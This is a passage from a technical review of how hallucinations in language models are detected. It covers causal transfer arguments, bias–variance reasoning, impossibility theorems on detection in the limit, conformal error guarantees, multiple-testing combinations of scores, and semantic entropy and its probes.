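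Applying this result to a detector requires identifying the direct causes of error, showing that the detector's score measures them rather than a side effect of them, and showing that answers with the same score are equally likely to be wrong across several datasets. Papers seldom do any of these. Kong and colleagues go further than most by modelling the internal states as a causal graph and intervening on it, but whether an answer is false or unfaithful also depends on the facts or the source. According to a contribution to the published *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a causal discovery is difficult to validate using only the data at hand.

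A detector can rank answers well on a new dataset even if the relation between its scores and the error rate changes. For example, answers with low, medium and high scores might be wrong 10%, 20% and 40% of the time on one dataset and 30%, 50% and 80% of the time on another, so higher scores still go with more errors. A detector could transfer in this way, but the proof would not be the reason.

Causal predictors have a poor record in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared them with ordinary models on 16 tasks, such as predicting diabetes, poverty and hospital deaths. On all 16, models that used every available feature were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to causes of the outcome. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to the restricted models also helped. Nastl and Hardt say that these results do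 not contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for this kind of data.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable, while many non-causal ones barely changed. In their simulation, a model with all the features performed better when the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome, and the causal model performed better when that relation changed sign. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer another explanation, which is that hidden common causes vary between environments. Extra features can then help by carrying information about those hidden causes, even if the features cause nothing.

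How much theory helps therefore depends on the size of the shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with a few labelled examples from the new setting. Causal knowledge helps most under large shifts, which separate good candidate predictors from bad ones. If two candidates differ too little to be told apart with the labelled examples available, no method can reliably take advantage of the better one. A probe that uses every side effect of hallucination may therefore be the better choice for data that differs only slightly from its training set.

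### Fewer parameters to fit

The second argument for theory needs no stable cause. A derivation that fixes the formula leaves less to fit, so the detector has fewer chances to learn accidents of its training data. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the advantage of simple rules with a standard decomposition of expected squared error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

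Fitting the same method to many training samples of the same size can give different predictions for each sample. Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around that average. Noise is error that no method could remove.

A theory might reduce a detector's bias but increase its variance enough to make it worse overall. Suppose a derived score has a squared bias of 0.01 but a variance of 0.06, because its designer had to use training data to choose the layers and the weights of several terms. A crude score has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.01. Leaving out noise, which is the same for both, the derived score has an error of 0.07 and the crude one 0.05. With four times as much training data, the variances might fall to a quarter, and the derived score would then have the lower error, 0.025 compared with 0.0425.

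The classic evidence that crude scores can predict better than fitted ones comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared regression, which fits a weight to each predictor, with putting the predictors on a common scale and adding them up. In one study, both methods were used to predict professors' ratings of graduate students from test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college. The equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for regression on students it had not been fitted to. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, although that figure covers only 23 students.

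| Prediction | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors' ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Regression won clearly in the study with the most people per predictor, as the decomposition would suggest. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they beat equal weights. A linear probe on OPT-6.7b has 4,096 predictors, so it would need 61,000 to 82,000 labelled answers. That range is only a rough guide, because designers can use far fewer answers if they penalise large weights.

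Equal weighting still requires knowing which variables matter and in which direction. Dawes had to know in advance that higher grades predict better ratings, and he summed up the method as having to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Nobody knows in advance whether the 1,307th number in a hidden state should count for or against an answer. The best argument for theory from Dawes's work is probably that a theory that supplies a few relevant quantities and their signs may be useful even if it does not specify their weights.

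Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the original comparison was flawed because it tested regression, but not equal weighting, on new cases. They report a fairer test by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein on 20 datasets, where equal weighting, which just adds up the predictors, still beat regression on average. An even simpler rule called take-the-best did better than both. To guess which of two cities is larger, it uses the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a top-division football team, and moves to the next clue only if the first does not distinguish them. It used 2.4 clues per decision on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

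Chater and colleagues challenged this result, finding that a neural network and other flexible methods overtook take-the-best when they had plenty of training data. Brighton replied that their test set included the training examples, which favours methods that memorise. With separate test data, take-the-best won at every sample size on the city problem. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment in which take-the-best has no bias, where it had higher variance than a more complicated version of itself and therefore lost to it.

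In *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, Parpart, Jones and Love question the contrast between simple rules and full statistical models. They prove that two simple rules are extreme cases of Bayesian models, which combine prior assumptions with data. As the assumptions become stronger, the models turn into the rules. A detector's designer can likewise start from theory and adjust it using data.

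The argument that theory helps because it leaves fewer parameters to fit applies equally to answer length, a heuristic with nothing to fit. Theory-based detectors also often have more to fit than they seem to. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* notes that ReDeEP, a detector based on the model's internals that needs no labelled training set, still depends on settings chosen separately for each dataset.

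The decomposition also assumes that training and test data come from the same population. A new dataset can add bias that reducing variance will not remove. If longer answers are more likely to contain hallucinations on one dataset and less likely to on another, a detector that counts tokens and is fitted to the first will fail on the second, however few parameters it has.

### Knowing when a detector will fail

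A theory can also help users identify when not to trust its detector. For example, a detector that measures uncertainty should not be trusted to catch confident misconceptions. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested this case by controlling the strength of misleading associations in what a model learned. The resulting errors were confident and consistent, and evaded standard detectors. A user who expected such errors could send questions about common misconceptions to a human expert.

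This only helps if the user can recognise the dangerous cases. *When the Wrong Key Wins* matches kinds of failure to suitable detectors, such as detectors that perturb the prompt when a local distraction has misled the model. But it classifies failures after the fact and does not offer the classification as a way to choose a detector for a new answer. Users can also learn a heuristic's limits by testing it, though it may have to fail first.

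### What each argument predicts

Researchers could tune a theory-based score, average token probability and a probe on one dataset, then test all three without further tuning on other datasets that use the same definition of hallucination.

If the theory is right about a stable cause of hallucination, the probe may perform better on the original dataset, but the theory-based score should overtake it as the new datasets become less similar to the original. The theory-based score should also outperform average token probability on the new datasets, and it should lose that advantage if researchers replace the quantity from the theory with another one.

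If theory helps only by leaving fewer parameters to fit, average token probability should transfer about as well as a theory-based score with equally few. The probe should do worst when it has few labelled examples and catch up as it gets more.

If the theory is useful because it predicts where its detector will fail, the detector need not have a higher average AUROC than the others. Before running the detector, researchers should sort the test questions into those where the theory implies it will work and those where the theory implies it will fail. If the theory is right, the AUROC should be well above 0.5 on the first group and close to 0.5 on the second.

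## What has been proved about detecting hallucinations?

Some theorems are about the task of detection rather than any particular score, so they apply to every detector. A proof that hallucinations can't be detected without labelled errors, for example, would count against average token probability, sample agreement and every theory-based score that needs no labels. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a similar-sounding result in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

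### The detection game

Karbasi and colleagues imagine a numbered list of possible worlds, each a set of the statements true in it. One of these worlds is real, and the detector is given the list but not which world is the real one. They represent the language model as the set of everything it might output, and say it hallucinates if any statement in that set is false in the real world.

At each step of the game, an adversary shows the detector one more true statement. The adversary chooses the order but must eventually show every true statement. The detector can also make a finite number of queries, such as whether a statement is true in world 12 or whether the model would output it. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. The detector wins if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards, even if it can never identify that step. Computing time and the number of examples are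 unlimited.

The main theorem is that a detector can win exactly when a learner could win an older game, called identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. In Gold's game the learner sees the same true statements and must settle on which world is real. (Gold was interested in how people learn languages, so the papers call the worlds "languages".)

One half of the proof is easy, because a learner that has settled on the real world can check whether the model's outputs are true in it. If it checks the first n statements at step n, it eventually reaches any false output.

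For the other half, suppose some detector wins its game. The learner can then use it to find the real world. At step 100, the learner takes the first hundred worlds on the list and discards any in which a statement already shown is false. It then runs the detector on each remaining world, as though a model had output everything in it, and guesses the first world that the detector does not flag. The learner discards a world that lacks some true statement when that statement appears. The examples never rule out a world that contains all the true statements plus some false ones, but a model that output everything in it would be hallucinating, so the detector eventually flags it.

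### Why true statements are not enough

An example adapted from *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) shows how the detector can fail. It has statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All of them are true in world 0, and in every other world n, only statement n is false. The model outputs every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except world 0.

The adversary starts by showing statements 2, 3, 4 and so on, holding back statement 1. If the detector never flags the model, the adversary continues for ever, so world 1 is the real one and the detector loses. If the detector does flag the model, the adversary shows statement 1 and holds back the lowest-numbered statement it has not yet shown, say 58. The examples now fit world 58, so the detector must eventually flag the model again, and the adversary then shows 58 and holds back another. If this continues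 for ever, every statement appears, so the real world is world 0, where the model never hallucinates, but the detector has flagged it infinitely often.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification in 1980. Every world must have a finite "tell-tale" set of true statements that no smaller world on the list also contains. One world is smaller than another if its true statements are only some of the other's. World 0 has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of its statements leaves out at least one, and the world that lacks only that statement contains the whole set. Many natural collections fail in the same way. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the example of the collection of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a very simple kind of pattern-matching program can recognise.

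Karbasi and colleagues offer a different example, in which the first set contains the multiples of 1, the second the multiples of 2, and so on. The example is mistaken, though the theorem does not depend on it. The learner can identify these sets by always guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. If the set is the multiples of 6, for instance, the guess is correct once 6 has appeared.

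### What labelled errors change

Karbasi and colleagues then change one rule so that the adversary must show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. A detector can win this version for every countable collection of worlds. It flags the model if the model would output any statement already labelled "false". The detector never flags a model that doesn't hallucinate. If the model does hallucinate, one of its false outputs eventually appears with its label, and the detector is right from then on. If world 58 is the real one in the example above, the detector is right once statement 58 has appeared.

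Labels can also be less informative than this. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one in each pair is true, but not which. When the data contain no mistakes, the learner can identify fewer collections from such pairs than from true statements. When there are mistakes, pairs are sometimes better. Suppose the possible worlds are those in the example except world 0. If one of the supposedly true statements may be false, the adversary can show every statement, and the examples then fit every world equally well. With pairs, if world 58 is real, every correct pair includes statement 58, so a few wrong pairs stand out.

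Pairs can tolerate any finite number of mistakes in this example. If the number is unlimited, an adversary can make any two worlds indistinguishable. A labelling method that is wrong even 1% of the time makes unlimited mistakes in an endless stream, so these results do not guarantee success with the labels researchers actually have.

### Do the theorems favour fitted detectors?

Karbasi and colleagues read too much into their proof when they think it explains why detectors benefit from examples of errors labelled by experts, citing SAPLMA, the probe described earlier, as an example. The winning detector is a lookup table that can only recognise errors somebody has already labelled, whereas a probe is meant to classify answers that nobody has labelled. A probe also scores individual answers, but the detector in the game gives a single verdict on the whole model, and that verdict is "hallucinates"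 even if the model makes only one false statement among a billion true ones.

The impossibility result is no closer to real label-free detectors. In the game, the model either outputs a statement or does not, so the detector cannot use token probabilities or disagreement between repeated samples, which average token probability and SelfCheckGPT rely on. Adding probabilities to the game would not by itself make detection possible, because the adversary could choose a model that gives its false statements the highest probabilities. The detector would also need an assumption, such as that models are usually less certain when they are wrong.

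The theorem therefore supports the modest conclusion that, without examples of errors, a detector needs some assumption that connects the model's behaviour to the truth. A theory can supply one, but so can the hunch behind sample agreement. The theorem does not explain why trained probes beat label-free scores in the controlled experiments in PARALLAX.

Success "in the limit" also puts no bound on how many examples a detector may need. Suppose that no statement is longer than 50 words and that the vocabulary is fixed. There are then only finitely many statements, and a detector can succeed in the limit using true ones alone, by flagging the model if it would output anything the adversary has not yet shown. This works once every true statement has appeared. Until then the detector treats every true statement it has not seen as false, so it is useless in practice. Someone building a detector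 needs to know how many labelled errors are enough for a given accuracy, which Karbasi and colleagues list as an open question.

They argue that the impossibility result is relevant because the game is easier than reality in several ways. The examples contain no mistakes, every statement is clearly true or false, and computing power is unlimited. If detection fails even then, they argue, it should be harder still in practice. But the game is also harder than reality because the detector must eventually be perfect, whichever world is real, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 would fail the game even though it could be very useful in a hospital.

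Later papers sometimes leave out these conditions. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the result as showing that detection is "provably impossible" from correct examples alone, without mentioning that this depends on the collection and on what counts as success.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a different argument, diagonalisation. For any list of models that can be numbered, it constructs correct answers that differ from each model's answers on infinitely many questions. The theorem also applies to a second language model used as a detector, so no such detector can be perfect. But a detector that makes one mistake in every million answers also makes infinitely many mistakes, so the theorem can't help anyone choose between two imperfect detectors.

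### Generating and judging

A model that writes only true answers must in some sense be able to distinguish them from false ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea as an inequality for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to be good assistants.

Let $V$ be the set of valid answers and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ the numbers of answers in each. The model produces an error with probability $\text{err}$. Now give the same model a test in which half the items are valid answers drawn from its training data and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $E$. Classify an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items that this rule gets wrong. (The subscript stands for "Is it valid?") Then

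$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's outputs have a probability above $1/|E|$ and how often text from the training data does.

The proof covers the two ways the rule can go wrong. First, it may accept an error. Each error makes up $1/|E|$ of the random errors in the test, and the model generates each accepted error with a higher probability than that, so accepted errors are at least as common in the model's output as among the random errors. Second, the rule may reject a valid answer because the model gives it a low probability. If $\delta$ is small, low-probability answers are about as common in the model's output as in the training data. At most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output can be low-probability valid answers, since there are at most $|V|$ of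 them, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the low-probability output must be errors. The factor of two arises because valid answers and errors each make up half of the test.

Suppose, for example, that a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. The rule misclassifies only the valid date, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ 0.5. Since no date is above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

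Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, and argue that real data would only make matters worse. They expect $\delta$ to be small in base models because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Further training can increase $\delta$. They reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Because $\delta$ need not be small, they reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never makes an error. The inequality allows this because the program's $\delta$ is large.

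A related theorem gives a rough lower bound on how often base models should hallucinate about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version that did not cover prompts or answers of "I don't know". These results support the idea that ignorance is a common cause of hallucination across many subjects. They do not cover misconceptions that models copy from false statements in their training data.

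Even under the inequality, a model that hallucinates can be good at detecting hallucinations. Suppose a model gives the correct birthday a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the 364 wrong dates. It is wrong half the time, but each wrong date has a probability of only about 0.0014, so ranking its answers by probability would separate right from wrong perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

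A model can also do well on the test and still be a poor detector. Suppose the model gives one wrong date a probability of 0.9 and the correct date 0.1. The rule accepts both and rejects the other 363, so it misclassifies only about 0.14% of the test. But the model's own answers are wrong 90% of the time, and ranking them by probability puts every wrong answer ahead of every right one. The test uses random errors, most of which are easy to reject, while a detector has to catch the errors the model actually makes, which tend to be ones it gives a high probability.

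### Guarantees on the error rate

Conformal methods offer a theorem that applies to finite data. Suppose a developer has 99 answers known to be hallucinated and a score for how good an answer looks, and accepts a new answer only if at most four of the 99 score at least as high.

If the new answer is also hallucinated, there are now 100 hallucinated answers. Assume that they are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it would be if they were all random draws from the same source. The new answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the developer accepts it only if it is in the top five. A hallucinated answer therefore passes at most 5% of the time. In general, with $n$ hallucinated answers and a limit of $k$ that look as good or better, the figure is

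$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

A random score like the one described earlier would also meet this guarantee, but it would accept only 5% of correct answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) concludes that a conformal method's usefulness depends mainly on the choice of score.

A score that accepts 60% of correct answers and 5% of hallucinated ones meets the same guarantee as the random score, which accepts 5% of both. If half of all answers are hallucinated, hallucinations make up about 8% of the answers the better score accepts and half of those the random score accepts. The guarantee does not limit this share, which rises to 43% for the better score if 90% of all answers are hallucinated.

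The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 answers the developer might have collected, so the true rate for any one set may be higher or lower. If the answers are independent random draws and there are no ties, about 44% of such sets give a rate above 5%, though usually not far above. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) reports this kind of variation for a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest should be correct with a chosen probability. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of correct answers closely matched the target, but results varied between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

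The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (2024) explains that calibration on wrongly labelled data gives a guarantee about data with the same kind of wrong labels. If a crude measure of word overlap marks many correct answers as hallucinated, the developer has limited how often answers with low overlap pass, rather than how often false ones do.

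### When the data change

The proof assumes that the new answer is exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the 99 old answers are about trivia, where the model tends to sound unsure when it is wrong, and the new questions are about mathematics, where it makes mistakes confidently. If 30% of the wrong mathematical answers look better than all but four of the wrong trivia answers, that 30% will pass. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption is false in this case. Bakman and colleagues' threshold for P(True), described earlier, missed its target by a similar margin when they set it on mathematics and used it on trivia.

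*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that exchangeability also fails when the task stays the same but the procedure that generates the scores changes. For example, raising the sampling temperature after calibration could make every set of samples look less consistent.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold as new labelled data arrive. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried this on tables of business records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The adjustments restored the promised error rate on average, but made the predictions much less informative. Standard statistical tests for a change in the data detected one in every task, so they could not be used to predict where the guarantee would fail badly. The study did not test language-model answers, but the difficulty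 is general.

A conformal guarantee is weak evidence that theory helps on unfamiliar data, because the guarantee is strongest when the new data come from the same source as the old. Fitted probes also work best in that case.

### Combining several scores

The guarantee might still be valuable if the theory behind it also led to a better ranking. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) report that it does in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. Their method combines several existing scores using the statistics of multiple testing, which deals with the false alarms that accumulate across many tests, as in the search through layers described earlier.

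The method samples 20 answers to a question and computes each score from them. The scores include semantic entropy and several of its variants, the word overlap between samples (lexical similarity), and a "spectral" score that roughly counts how many different meanings the samples express. The method then compares each score with the scores of 1,000 calibration questions that the model tends to answer correctly. If $c$ of these have a score at least as high as the new question's, the conformal p-value is

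$$\frac{1 + c}{1 + 1000}$$

A small p-value means that the new question looks more suspicious than nearly all the questions the model can answer. The method sorts the p-values of the $K$ scores from smallest to largest and flags the question if, for any $j$, the $j$th smallest is no greater than

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right)} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the user will tolerate and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin for the limited number of calibration questions. With five scores, $\alpha$ at 10% and no safety margin, the five thresholds are about 0.009, 0.018, 0.026, 0.035 and 0.044. One very suspicious score is enough to flag a question, and so are five moderately suspicious ones with p-values of 0.04.

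With enough calibration questions, the false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ for nearly every calibration set, not just on average. The proof comes from earlier work by Magesh and others on recognising unfamiliar inputs to neural networks. This guarantee limits how often the method flags questions that the model can answer, so a detector that never flags anything would satisfy it. The guarantee in the example with 99 hallucinated answers instead limited how many hallucinations passed.

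Li and colleagues label whole questions rather than individual answers. They count a question as correctly answered if at least 18 of its 20 samples share enough wording with the reference answer, and otherwise as hallucinated, though they relax this rule for some datasets. This definition favours the scores they test, because samples that match the same reference generally agree with one another. If only 12 samples match, the question counts as hallucinated and the samples will probably disagree. The labels therefore partly reflect disagreement between samples, which may help to explain why so many of the AUROCs are around 0.9.

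The comparison covers seven individual scores and two simple ways of combining them, averaging and majority voting. The table gives AUROCs. In the first row, the best single score is the one with the highest overall average, and in the other rows it is the best one for that setting.

| Setting | Multiple testing | Best single score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all settings | 0.894 | 0.875 (spectral) | 0.872 |
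| CoQA, Llama-2-13B, labels from a language model | 0.919 | 0.938 (spectral) | 0.887 |
| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.761 | 0.819 (spectral) | 0.471 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.741 | 0.838 (lexical similarity) | 0.719 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.622 | 0.756 (lexical similarity) | 0.647 |

CoQA is a set of conversational questions about short passages. With word-overlap labels, multiple testing did best on CoQA for all four main models, but by small margins. For Llama-2-13B, its AUROC was 0.909, against 0.900 for the spectral score. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, multiple testing caught 74.9% of the questions with hallucinated answers, and the best single score caught 72.5%. When a language model supplied the labels instead, the spectral score did best for all four models on both CoQA and TriviaQA.

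The method's main advantage is that it can still work when some of the scores it combines are bad. On Qwen3-4B, whose answers were longer, two of the semantic-entropy variants had AUROCs of about 0.35, which lowered the plain average to 0.471, but multiple testing still reached 0.761. A plausible reason, from the theory, is that one strong signal is enough to flag a question, and a useless score cannot cancel it out as it can in an average. Bad scores can still hurt the method, though. On school mathematics, where most of the scores were close to chance, it fell well short of plain word overlap, and for one of the two models it also did worse than averaging.

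Averaging is a reasonable substitute for the theory-based part of the method, so the overall difference of 0.022 is the best available estimate of what that part contributes to the ranking. The theorem does not predict this gain, because it would hold even if all the scores were random. A small classifier fitted to the same scores would be a harder comparison. Li and colleagues did not include one, although their method also needs labelled data, namely 1,000 questions already marked as correctly answered.

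They also did not test transfer. In one experiment, which they describe as a stress test for unknown kinds of question, they calibrated on a mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA and tested on each. The AUROC changed by less than 0.003, but both test datasets were in the mixture. A guarantee for a mixture also does not extend to its parts, so a false-alarm rate of 10% overall could be 2% on trivia and 18% on conversational questions. Calibrating on TriviaQA alone and counting false alarms on GSM8K would be a much more informative test.

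## Do uncertainty scores derived from probability theory beat simpler ones?

Semantic entropy is the best-known detector derived from probability theory. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, began with the entropy of a model's answers, the measure of spread described earlier. Entropy over strings of tokens counts a change of wording as uncertainty, so they calculated it over meanings instead:

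$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is a meaning, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of all answers with that meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over either strings or meanings. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

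### From the definition to a detector

The detector samples about ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if a second language model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

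The simplest version, discrete semantic entropy, treats each group's share of the samples as its probability. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the score is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings score 2.30, and ten identical answers score 0, even if all ten are wrong.

The version that uses token probabilities has not always matched its definition. Kuhn and colleagues estimated semantic entropy by averaging $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight, and called this estimate unbiased. In the example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the rare meaning counts as much as the common one. Farquhar and colleagues later weighted each group by its probability, as the definition requires. The 2023 paper reported that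 semantic entropy predicted errors better than the baselines, but if those experiments used the formula as printed, they did not test entropy as defined.

The definition also implies that entropy cannot detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, as described earlier. If correct answers are always consistent, and 40% of wrong answers are too, even a perfect measurement of entropy would have an AUROC of only 0.8, because it would score the other 60% of wrong answers higher than correct ones but give the consistent 40% the same score as correct ones.

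Other failures come from how answers are grouped, not from the theory. One model, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The entailment judge put these in different groups, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation.

### The original comparison

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and school mathematics, using six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The models answered in full sentences without seeing any source text. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a linear probe trained on correctness. The probe did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset.

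The comparison with entropy over strings comes close to the substitution test described earlier, because the main change is from strings to meanings. The gain of 0.10 is good evidence that grouping by meaning helped these models. It is weaker evidence for using entropy, because the comparison did not include a simpler score based on the same groups, such as the share of samples outside the largest group (0.3 for groups of seven, two and one). The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full version, and it is in effect another measure of agreement between samples.

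They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, and labelled 150 claims from them by hand. Discrete semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than P(True) and simply asking the model to check itself. But when each method rejected the fifth of the claims it scored as most doubtful, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

### Predicting entropy from a hidden state

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because it requires sampling ten extra answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict it from the hidden state of a single answer. For each training question, they recorded a hidden state, sampled ten more answers and calculated discrete semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups and trained the probe to tell them apart. Training the probe doesn't require knowing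 the right answers.

Kossen and colleagues compared the entropy probe with an accuracy probe, the same kind of classifier trained on the same number of examples, but with each example labelled by whether the model's answer was correct. They trained each probe on one of four datasets and tested it on the other three. The datasets were TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (biology) and NQ Open (search queries). Because the probes differ mainly in what they learned to predict, this comparison bears directly on whether theory helps on new data. The table gives the entropy probe's lead in detecting wrong answers, in hundredths of AUROC, with standard errors.

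| Model | Answers | Lead on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short phrases | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short phrases | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short phrases | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short phrases | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Sentences | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Sentences | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

When the test questions came from the training dataset, the difference ranged from −2.0 to +2.8, so the entropy probe's advantage was almost entirely on datasets it wasn't trained on.

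Some details of the experiment could have affected the size of the entropy probe's lead. The two probes usually read different layers, because Kossen and colleagues chose the layers that worked best for each on familiar data. For Mistral-7B, these were the last five layers for the entropy probe and layers 12 to 16 for the accuracy probe. The choice of layers probably does not explain the result, since the entropy probe also transferred better when they compared the two layer by layer on Llama-2-7B. A bigger concern is that the lead for Llama-2-7B was particularly large on BioASQ, the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. Such questions tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible, so some of the lead may come from their format.

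Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the probe tracks changes in the model's uncertainty when the question stays the same. They gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

They suggest two reasons for the better transfer. A model's uncertainty may be easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model and on noisy labels. An accuracy probe may also learn shortcuts that fail on other datasets, such as recognising a subject on which the model does badly. These reasons favour training on the model's own uncertainty, whether or not it is measured with entropy, so a probe trained to predict the share of samples outside the largest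 group might transfer just as well.

In these experiments, the entropy probe did worse on new datasets than sampled semantic entropy. It also did worse than entropy over strings and P(True), though it has the practical advantage of needing about a tenth of their compute.

### Another scoring rule, another score

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, show that the theory behind entropy can also lead to a much simpler score. They start from proper scoring rules, which penalise probabilistic forecasts in such a way that reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest average penalty. They define a model's uncertainty as an expected penalty $S$ and split it into two terms:

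$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[S(p_{\tilde w}, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[S(p_w, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[S(p_{\tilde w}, y) - S(p_w, y)\big]$$

The answer $y$ comes from the model in use, $w$, whose probabilities are $p_w$. The models $\tilde w$ are others that the same training data could plausibly have produced. The first term on the right measures how spread out the model's own answers are, and the second measures how far the other plausible models disagree with it. Averaging over all those models is impractical, so Aichberger and colleagues, like most researchers, keep only the first term and drop the part of the theory that concerns what the model might have failed to learn.

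The score depends on the choice of penalty. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at $-\log p(y)$, so the first term becomes entropy. The zero-one rule sets the penalty at 0 if $y$ is the model's most likely answer and 1 otherwise, so the first term becomes one minus the probability of the most likely answer. If the model gives Paris, Rome and London probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first term is 0.94 under the logarithmic rule and 0.5 under the zero-one rule.

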